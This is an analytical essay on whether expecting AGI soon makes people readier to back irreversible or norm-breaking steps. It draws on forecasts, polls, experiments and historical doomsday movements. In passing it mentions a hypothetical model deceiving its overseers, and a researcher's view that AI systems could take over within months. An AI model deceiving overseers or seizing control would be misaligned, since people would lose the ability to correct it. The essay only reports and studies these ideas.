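# How belief in short AGI timelines affects willingness to take irreversible steps

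## What are short timelines, irreversible steps and broken norms?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people who build AI, and some who fear it, have "short timelines", meaning they expect AGI within a few years. A few of them conclude that ordinary caution no longer fits the situation. One camp wants to build AGI before a rival does. Another wants to ban it, and some people would break promises or laws to stop it. Much of this would be hard to undo if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

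Suppose that in December 2026 an engineer at an AI company expects AGI in three years. She has seen internal test results that she thinks show the company's next model deceiving its overseers, but she has promised to keep such results secret. She could send them to a newspaper today. In a year or two she will probably have lost that chance, because the company is handing more of its research to AI systems and giving fewer staff access to the results. If she leaks the documents, nobody can make them secret again, and a rival may learn something useful from them. If she waits, she may find out that she misread the tests, or that she read them correctly but can no longer do anything about it.

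What she means by "AGI in three years" depends first on how she defines "AGI". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines it as systems that can do most paid work in many fields at least as well as humans. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, uses two other milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" comes when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The two sound similar, but in the 2023 survey the median answer was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment, although the definition requires only that people could build the machines. They also note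 that rewording a single definition can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

"In three years" is equally imprecise, because a timeline is a probability distribution over dates and a single year leaves most of it out. The respondents who put even odds on high-level machine intelligence by 2047 also gave it a 10% chance by 2027. Even these figures depend on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each set and how to combine the curves.

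In a more recent example, an essay on the blog Multiplier reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research and development at roughly 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Someone with these views might say "2031" if asked for one date, but would still see a one in four chance of it happening within two years and an even chance that it takes until after March 2031.

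Hazard is the chance that something happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If F(t) is the probability of arrival by the end of year t, the hazard in year t is (F(t) − F(t−1)) / (1 − F(t−1)). Greenblatt puts 75% of the probability after September 2028, including 25% in the following thirty months. Someone who reached September 2028 without seeing the milestone would therefore face a 25/75, or one in three, chance of it over those thirty months, which is about 15% a year. With a true deadline, the hazard would be zero until the day itself and 100% on that day. If the hazard instead stays at 15% a year, the outlook in 2029 is the same as it was in 2028, and the engineer has no date by which they must act.

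### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful.

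The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long. If real-work horizons were doubling as fast as METR's, that gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October. If that holds, the delay has no obvious limit.

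Forecasters who follow these data closely shortened their timelines considerably during 2026. One such group is the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would choose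 it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The same update gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

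In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Recent experience favours the earlier forecasts. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

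But eighteen months is a short record, and most of the forecasts Todd scored were about benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now. Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

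### The date and the danger

People often confuse timelines with risk estimates. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, while a risk estimate is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is the chance of AGI by 2030 multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if AGI arrives by then. If two people both give AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, but one puts that second probability at 2% and the other at 40%, their overall risk estimates are 1% and 20%. They are unlikely to agree on what to do.

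*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic that show the difference between a timeline and a belief about danger. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) by 2030, which is a timeline. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. His view combines a timeline with a belief about danger, and the case for a pause needs both.

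The two numbers affect each other. An early arrival leaves governments and researchers less time to prepare, so many people think AGI in 2028 would be more dangerous than the same AGI in 2040. Even someone who is sure of both numbers needs a third, for how much the proposed step would reduce the danger. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change the odds. The engineer could be right about the date and the model, and her leak could still achieve nothing.

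### From a pause to a death

A step is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects within the time that matters without unacceptable expense or sacrifice. Most steps fall somewhere between fully reversible and fully irreversible. Irreversibility is distinct from being drastic or norm-breaking. A drastic step is a large one that requires major expense or sacrifice, or is far from normal practice. A norm-breaking step violates a law, a promise or a widely held moral rule that the person would normally respect.

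| Step | What people can undo later | Drastic? | Norm-breaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company halts a training run for three months | Nearly everything; it has lost three months, and perhaps its lead | Mildly | No |
| A legislature bans large training runs for two years | The ban expires, but firms that moved abroad may stay there | Yes | No |
| An employee breaks a promise of confidentiality | Some of the trust, slowly; the secret is out for good | It depends on the secret | Yes |
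| A company puts a model's weights online for anyone to download | Almost nothing, once strangers have copies | Often not | No |
| A saboteur sets fire to a data center and kills a guard | The building | Yes | Yes |

People tend to overlook the case of a released model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model. Publishing them is a normal business decision that breaks no rule, but it is harder to reverse than a two-year national ban, which would make headlines around the world.

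A short timeline can itself make a step less reversible, because reversibility is defined relative to the period that matters. If a broken promise takes five years of good conduct to repair, someone who expects AGI in twenty years can treat it as a reversible mistake. For someone who expects AGI in three years, the damage will outlast the period she cares about. She would also find a law that expires after five years effectively permanent.

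Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Lifland and colleagues warn that if companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. No later policy could recover either. Sarma and colleagues think the uncertainty may not resolve before important decisions have to be made, so people can't count on knowing the answer first. Still, the engineer who waits a month can usually publish the month after, whereas she can't undo publishing. Economists call this ability to decide later option value, and she keeps it only as long as she has access.

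### Four routes from belief to conduct

One reason expecting AGI soon makes people readier to take irreversible steps is that they would learn less by waiting. Someone who expects AGI in twenty years can watch how models behave and how regulators respond before committing to anything drastic, while someone who expects it in three will see far less before it is too late to choose. This argument is weaker when evidence arrives quickly, as it did in 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasters learned more between August and November than they had expected to, and anyone who had taken an irreversible step in August would have done so without METR's findings on Anthropic.

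A short timeline also makes future cooperation worth less. People keep promises partly because they will need others to trust them later. Suppose a good reputation brings one unit of benefit a year, and each year there is a chance h that AGI changes the world so much that the reputation stops mattering. The expected future benefit is (1 − h)/h units, which is 49 units if h is 2% and fewer than six if h is 15%. The calculation depends on reputations becoming worthless once AGI exists, which is far from obvious. If the same people and governments are still there afterwards, with more at stake, a record of kept promises might be worth more than it is now.

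Someone may also think that this is the last chance to act. That may be true for the engineer, because she is about to lose her access regardless of when AGI arrives. It is much less clear for humanity as a whole. Multiplier separates the date of a capability from the dates of the decisions that matter most, and reports that Greenblatt places only about 15% of "decision importance" before 2029 and 40% after 2036. A person can expect automated AI research by 2031 and still think that many important choices will come later.

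Finally, urgency can serve as an excuse for what someone wanted anyway. A company that profits from building quickly can say that AGI is coming regardless and that the responsible firm must get there first. An activist who always disliked the industry can say that there is no time for legislation. A rough test is what the person favoured when AGI seemed further off. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. For the agreement, they point to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which their group had published by August, before its forecast jumped. The new forecast therefore did not produce the proposal, but this does not prove the forecast was a pretext, since the group already thought time was short. A convenient forecast can also be accurate. Company leaders had obvious reasons to talk up their products, yet in Todd's scoring they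 came closer than the superforecasters did.

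## Do people who expect AGI sooner support more drastic measures?

If short timelines make people more willing to support drastic steps, persuading people that AGI is close should raise their support for such steps. One experiment comes close to testing this. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024 and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace a wide range of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups read a different arrival date for this AI (2026, 2030 or 2060), while a control group got no date. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about losing work, and gave opinions on several policies.

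Menon and Zhang found that forecasts with earlier dates did not make people more worried about job loss than forecasts with later dates. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. These results did not fit the usual reading of construal level theory, which concerns how distance in time changes people's judgments. On that reading, a danger two years away should feel more pressing than one thirty-six years away. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy preferences.

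The most distant date had the clearest effect. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that this was worry about the next decade. People who had read about a change 36 years off were more worried about the next ten years than people who had read about a change two years off, which makes little sense if they took both forecasts at face value. Menon and Zhang suspect that they didn't, and that 2060 simply sounded more believable than 2026. They did not test this explanation. (The UC Merced article also states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but the abstract of the journal article contradicts it.)

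If the explanation is right, we can learn little from the experiment about people who really do expect AGI soon. A forecast can change people's policy views only by changing the date they expect, and these forecasts barely did that. Suppose reading "2026" made people expect automation one year sooner, and each year sooner added one percentage point to support for limits on automation. Support would then be ten points higher among people who expected automation ten years sooner, but the experimenters would have had to detect a difference of one point. With about 610 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be five to six points on a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly.

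The policies were also mild. Retraining and a basic income help people who have lost their jobs, and a later legislature could repeal either. Limits on automation come closer to a drastic measure, but Menon and Zhang did not ask about banning AI, giving the government emergency powers or breaking a law. They also did not ask about catastrophe, and someone can expect to lose a job in two years and still see no reason to suspend normal politics.

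The experiment also dates from March 2024, when a forecast of transformative AI by 2026 may well have sounded like hype. The same two-year warning might sound more plausible today. If the effects were limited because people doubted the forecast, a repeat of the experiment should find larger ones. The 2024 result does show that announcing an early date, on its own, is a poor way to win support for a policy.

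### People who feel that the end is near

Psychologists have found a clearer pattern by asking people what they already believe about the end of the world. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people to develop a questionnaire on the subject. It covers five dimensions of belief:

- how soon the end will come;
- how far humans will cause it;
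- how far God or another supernatural force will cause it;
- how much influence the respondent personally has over it;
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

They then gave the questionnaire to 1,409 US adults in mid-2025, after publishing their analysis plan. The sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Each participant also read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). Unregulated AI was among the technological risks. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it.

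Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, lists the extreme actions as spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. Felton also reports that 28.9% of people agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who felt the end of the world was close rated the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action. The same was true of people who thought humans would cause the end, while those who thought divine forces controlled it were less willing to support preventive measures. People who felt some personal control over the outcome were more willing to accept dramatic government intervention. These results count against an older idea that people who believe the end is near stop caring about the future. Billet thinks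 they care a great deal, and that what they do depends on what they think is coming.

StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. Those figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4, which is substantial for a survey of attitudes. But they cover end-of-world beliefs in general, so the feeling that the end is near presumably explains less by itself. StudyFinds gives no figure for support for extreme action, the outcome that matters most here.

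The patterns held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism and checked whether conspiratorial thinking or religious fundamentalism could explain them. But the researchers did not assign beliefs at random, so some other trait could produce both the belief and the support, such as a tendency to agree with strong statements. That tendency would help explain a result that puzzled Billet and colleagues: people who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk and also gave more support to extreme action against it. Billet told DW that people who see a role for themselves in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate threats that distress others. This explains their tolerance of risk but not their support for measures such as martial law.

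The study is also hard to apply to AGI because "the end is near" combines a date with a catastrophe, so participants' answers mix timelines with risk estimates. The date is vague too, since a thirty-year-old who expects the world to end in their lifetime may have fifty years in mind. Only about 280 of the 1,409 participants would have answered about technological risks, which included AI.

Differences by age also give reason to doubt that a general sense of doom explains attitudes to AI. In this study, belief that the end is near mostly declined with age, except among evangelical Protestants and Muslims. But older people are more concerned about AI. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of US likely voters, 73% of those aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35.

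All of this evidence comes from survey answers that had no consequences for the respondents. Supporting martial law in a survey is easier than the choice that followers of the preacher Harold Camping faced in 2011, when researchers offered them real money they could collect only after the day they expected the world to end.

Menon and Zhang's null result and this correlation are compatible. Beliefs about the date may matter a great deal, and a short passage in a survey may be too weak to change them. The same temperament may also produce both a sense of imminent doom and a taste for drastic measures, in which case changing the date people expect would not change their support. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to shift people's expectations and then measure whether their support changed too.

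### What AI experts want

People who know AI well might react to a predicted date for AGI differently from the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. It defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and that possibly has other advanced abilities. One of the strongest correlations in the survey was between when participants expected AGI and how seriously they took the dangers of AI.

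This result doesn't show whether people who expect AGI sooner support more drastic measures, because the question was about when people should build AGI, not when they will. Participants could choose "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or developing more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible. A participant who thinks AGI will kill everyone would choose "never" whether they expect it in 2028 or 2080.

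The result still connects beliefs about danger to support for restraint. Field asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. This difference is unsurprising, and it leaves open whether when people expect AGI affects their support for restraint.

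The survey item closest to a forecast is the statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", with which 42% agreed. Academics averaged 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86. But the statement also combines timing with a judgment about priorities, so someone who expects AGI in fifty years might still disagree with it because they think AGI is worth worrying about now.

The figures for safety researchers deserve little weight. This group made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten of the 111. All nine averages Field reports for them are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimals, so as few as seven people may have answered. Most came from a single fellowship programme. The overall survey had a response rate of about 10%, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

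Field also ran a small experiment in which participants rated the same statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen for its vivid scenario set in the near future. Another, included for comparison, was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned about AI overall, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the contrasting texts produced similar reactions. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. One participant complained of naive extrapolation from a graph. Menon and Zhang suspected similar disbelief among the public, but this participant was an expert who could say what was wrong with the argument.

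### Support for a pause without a deadline

Many Americans say they want AI development slowed or stopped, even when pollsters give them no timeline. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2024) reports that 63% of US adults in the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences.

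The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found 64% support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe.

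| Poll | Measure | Alternative on offer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS 2023 (Anthis and colleagues) | Ban on AI smarter than humans | None; agree or disagree | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Immediate pause until proven safe | None; support or oppose | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | The same temporary ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
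| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | None; agree or disagree | 82% |

The most informative result in the table is that support for the same ban, among the same voters, fell from 63% to 21% when mandatory safety standards were offered as an alternative. Two-thirds chose the standards, which suggests that many had preferred the ban only to having no rules. Similarly, support for banning data centers locally fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data center subject to safety rules. A majority for a ban may therefore include many people who want some regulation but do not expect AGI soon.

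Questions that don't make people choose between alternatives probably overstate support too. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, respondents could support more than one approach. According to the pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 52% of people working in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in the same group, so some of them must have supported both.

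Wording can also reverse the majority view. In an older US poll by the research company Public First, a ban on new research into AI was one of only three policies that more people thought bad than good. When asked to choose, 43% wanted the United States to stay at the technological frontier, while 35% preferred responsible development even if countries such as China took the lead. "Research" sounds less dangerous than "systems more powerful than today's", and mentioning a rival country gives people a reason to continue development.

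In these polls, support for a ban or pause was 63% in 2023, 64% in 2025 and 63% in 2026 (when the alternative was no regulation), while many forecasters shortened their timelines by years. If expecting AGI sooner made people much more supportive of a ban, we might expect support to have risen. But the three pollsters used different questions and different kinds of sample, so the similar numbers could be a coincidence.

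Throughout, the public also thought advanced AI was close. In the 2023 AIMS data, the median forecast put sentient AI five years away. In the 2025 poll, 49% of respondents expected "expert-level AI" within two years, meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. The same share expected "superhuman AI" within five years. Respondents had also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. No one told respondents when advanced AI would arrive, but many may have had a date in mind.

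Between the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys, which were conducted before and after the launch of ChatGPT, people became more opposed to building AI with a mind of its own. They also expected sentient AI sooner, although the median forecast was five years both times. Anthis and colleagues also found that people felt more threatened by AI. The shorter forecasts or the greater sense of threat could have increased the opposition, or all three changes could have resulted from people seeing what ChatGPT could do.

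Researchers have better evidence on other causes of support for drastic measures. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 AIMS data to model support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced systems. Support for both was higher among people who saw greater risks in AI or trusted the government, and lower among those who trusted AI companies or AI itself. That fits Field's finding among experts. The model did not include when respondents expected AGI, so it cannot show whether that date helps predict support once perceived risk is taken into account.

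### The comparison nobody has published

No published survey seems to have answered this directly by comparing each person's AGI timeline with their support for drastic measures, though several research teams have collected much of the data needed to do so.

The Future of Life Institute's poll is the most obvious source, since it asked the same 2,000 people when they expect expert-level AI and whether they support a pause. Bryson Gillette breaks the results down by party, sex, age, income, education and knowledge of AI, but not by expected date. The overall totals don't show whether people with short timelines are more likely to support a pause. If 49% of people expect expert-level AI within two years and 64% support a pause, then between 13% and 49% of the sample hold both views. Support for a pause among those with short timelines could therefore be anything from 27% to 100%. At the low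 end, everyone else in the sample supports a pause, and at the high end, only 29% of them do.

The published subgroup results give conflicting hints. Among people whom the pollsters scored high on knowledge of what AI can already do, 86% thought someone would develop expert-level AI and 71% opposed developing it under current conditions, compared with 59% and 45% of low scorers. This suggests that people who take the prospect seriously are more likely to want to stop it. The income results suggest the opposite. People in households earning over $100,000 were more likely to expect expert-level AI than those in households earning under $50,000 (82% versus 67%), but an immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches only in the lower-income group. Both comparisons concern whether people expect expert-level AI at all, not when they expect it.

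The 2023 AIMS supplement may be more useful. It covered 1,099 people and included forecasts about AGI and questions on slowing or banning AI. The data are open, so anyone could easily add the expected date of AGI to Bullock and colleagues' model. The results would describe public opinion in 2023, but they would be the first direct evidence on this question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a newer survey that reached more experts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects from 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), participants also gave opinions on policies including a tax on computing power and a "Manhattan Project" that would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on speeding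 up AI research. Comparing participants' forecasts with their support for that project would show whether people who expect faster progress are more likely to favor it. Retraining for displaced workers was the most popular policy, but the list included no bans or emergency powers.

Averaging over everyone could still mislead. A short timeline might increase support for a ban among people who fear AGI and reduce it among people who look forward to it. Suppose a population is evenly split between these groups, and moving the expected date from 2040 to 2029 raises support by 12 points in the first group and lowers it by 12 points in the second. The average effect would be zero even though both groups changed their views. A useful study would therefore measure people's risk estimates separately from their timelines and report the effect of the date at each level of risk. It would also measure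 how much people think the proposed step would help.

A study that answered this question would also need to ask about different measures. A pause that ends when developers prove their systems safe is drastic but reversible, since a government could lift it next year. Of the researchers covered here, only Billet and colleagues asked about anything that clearly breaks ordinary political norms, and they did not ask when participants expected AGI. None of these researchers sampled enough of the people whose willingness matters most, such as AI company staff with access to a model's weights or confidential test results, to compare those who expect AGI in three years with those who expect it in twenty.

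## What do believers in a near end do when acting on it is costly?

Harold Camping, a preacher who ran the Christian network Family Radio, announced that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011. Everyone else would suffer on Earth for five months, until God destroyed it. Either way, money would be useless after 21 May. For *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) therefore asked Camping's followers to choose, with real money at stake, between $5 at once and a larger sum in four weeks.

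### $5 now or $500 after the end of the world

The researchers recruited Camping's followers outside a Bible study he led in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists outside a church in San Francisco on 14 May. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but their church teaches that nobody can know the date. The researchers dropped four of the 27 people from Alameda: a mother and daughter who had discussed the experiment, and two visitors who did not belong to the group. This left 23 Family Radio followers and 29 Adventists.

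Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The smallest amount they circled was their cutoff. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count and, if it did, drew a ball. Participants who had circled the amount on the ball got a check for it, dated four weeks ahead. The others got a $5 check they could cash immediately. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. It rewards honesty because a participant's answer affects only whether they accept the amount drawn, not its size. Someone who would wait for $10 but claims to need $100 could end up with $5 today when they would rather have had the $50 drawn.

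The Adventists' median cutoff was $7, and their average was about $20. Nearly all the Family Radio followers preferred $5 now to any amount on offer, and only one had a cutoff below $500, at $200. Augenblick and colleagues used these choices to estimate how sure the followers were. Let p be the probability that the world continues, and let δ be the value today of a dollar in four weeks if it does. If someone finds $5 now and $v in four weeks equally good, then 5 = δpv. The median Adventist's cutoff of $7 gives δ = 5/7, if Adventists expect the world to last the month. With the same δ, v = 500 gives p = 1.4%. So the typical follower thought there was at least a 98.6% chance that the end would come on time.

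The researchers also varied the cost of being wrong. The choice had a 50% chance of counting for some participants and a 6% chance for others. If the world continued and the choice counted, someone who had circled every amount above $5 would receive $79 on average. Refusing all of those amounts therefore cost an average of about $37 in the first group and less than $5 in the second. Neither the followers' cutoffs nor the Adventists' differed significantly between the two groups.

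Participants chose privately, so the followers were probably not just saying what their group wanted to hear. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016), the journal version, concludes that the beliefs were sincere. But 23 people from one Bible study are a small sample, and about half of those approached at the two sites declined after reading the consent form. Ethics rules also prevented much larger prizes, so nobody knows what the followers would have done if offered $500,000.

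Followers may also have felt that taking the later money was a lapse of faith. In the researchers' own model, followers expect salvation only if they believe completely, which gives them a reason to make themselves certain. They also may not have regarded the choice as private if they thought God was watching.

On average, the Adventists put the chance of Judgment Day coming in their lifetime at about 40%, yet they treated money much as people in laboratory studies do. Their belief and their behavior are consistent. If the 40% is spread over forty years at a constant hazard, the chance is about 1.3% a year, or 0.1% in any four weeks, which should raise a $7 cutoff by less than a cent. People who expect the end soon, but on no particular date, have little reason to change what they do this month.

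Most of Camping's followers had spent a lot of time telling others about his prediction, and several told the researchers they were making financial decisions based on the date. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. When the predicted hour passed, followers on an online forum began proposing new ones. The moderator suggested midnight in Jerusalem, and after that passed, someone pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time. They kept revising the time until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

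### Millerites, Xhosa and Aum Shinrikyo

In the early 1840s William Miller, a farmer and preacher from New York State, persuaded many Americans that Christ would return in 1843 or 1844. EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts his following at more than fifty thousand. According to Christian History Institute's *American Adventism*, Miller admitted his error a month after 21 March 1844 passed without incident. A follower then found biblical support for a delay of seven months and ten days, which moved the date to 22 October. The excitement revived, and more people than ever seemed to be waiting.

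Historians disagree about what the Millerites gave up. American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* (2026) reports that many gave away or abandoned their property and that some let their crops rot. Mass Moments' *Millerites Await End of the World* adds that they put on white robes and climbed mountains or trees to be nearer heaven. Land (1994), in *The Historians and the Millerites*, explains how such stories reached the textbooks. Clara Endicott Sears collected them in a popular book in 1924, relying partly on second-hand memories. In 1944 Francis Nichol, who edited the Seventh-day Adventists' church paper, argued that the stories of robes and insanity were hearsay. Most reviewers disliked his partisan tone but found him convincing. The historian David Rowe later concluded that Nichol had sometimes deliberately misinterpreted evidence and that nobody could prove Nichol's case.

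In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy finds only a few reports, mostly anecdotal, of Millerites abandoning their businesses. Probably some made real sacrifices and many more waited, but there isn't enough evidence to count them. After October, most lost faith in Miller's predictions. Some of the rest set new dates in the 1870s and 1880s, and their leaders later founded the Jehovah's Witnesses. Others stopped setting dates and became the Seventh-day Adventists, whose members were the comparison group in 2011.

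The Xhosa, in what is now South Africa, lost far more by acting on their belief. The British had defeated them in a war in 1853, and from 1854 an epidemic of lungsickness killed as many as 100,000 of their cattle. In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a girl of about sixteen, began to prophesy that the dead would rise and bring healthy new cattle if people killed their herds, destroyed their corn and stopped planting. Peires (1987) estimates in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* that about 85% of adult men obeyed. They killed some 400,000 cattle, and 40,000 people starved.

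This prophecy would be fulfilled only if people obeyed it, so believers could always blame a failure on disobedience. Five predicted dates passed between August 1856 and May 1857. After the first, King Sarhili announced that people had been selling their cattle instead of sacrificing them, and believers stopped selling live animals at a fair price. That made obedience much harder to reverse, because a man who had sold his herd could have bought another. Nongqawuse and her uncle also blamed the minority who refused to kill their cattle. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) describes believers trying to kill the minority's herds and destroy their gardens, almost to the point of civil war.

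Lungsickness made the sacrifice seem smaller, since many owners expected to lose their cattle anyway. Chief Anta's herds stayed healthy, and his was the only chiefdom that refused entirely. Chief Feni refused until his cattle fell sick in April 1857, then began killing them even though four predicted dates had passed. But disease can't be the whole explanation, because the Mfengu, allies of the British, also suffered terrible losses and almost all of them refused to kill what they had left.

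Killing cattle did not always show belief either. Some men did it because relatives threatened them with spears, and the councillor Gxabagxaba said he was obeying his king although he did not believe the prophets. The 85% figure is also uncertain. Peires calculated it from the fall in the male population of the seven most affected chiefdoms, treating nearly all the missing men as believers. Some unbelievers probably starved or fled too, and participation may have been lower elsewhere.

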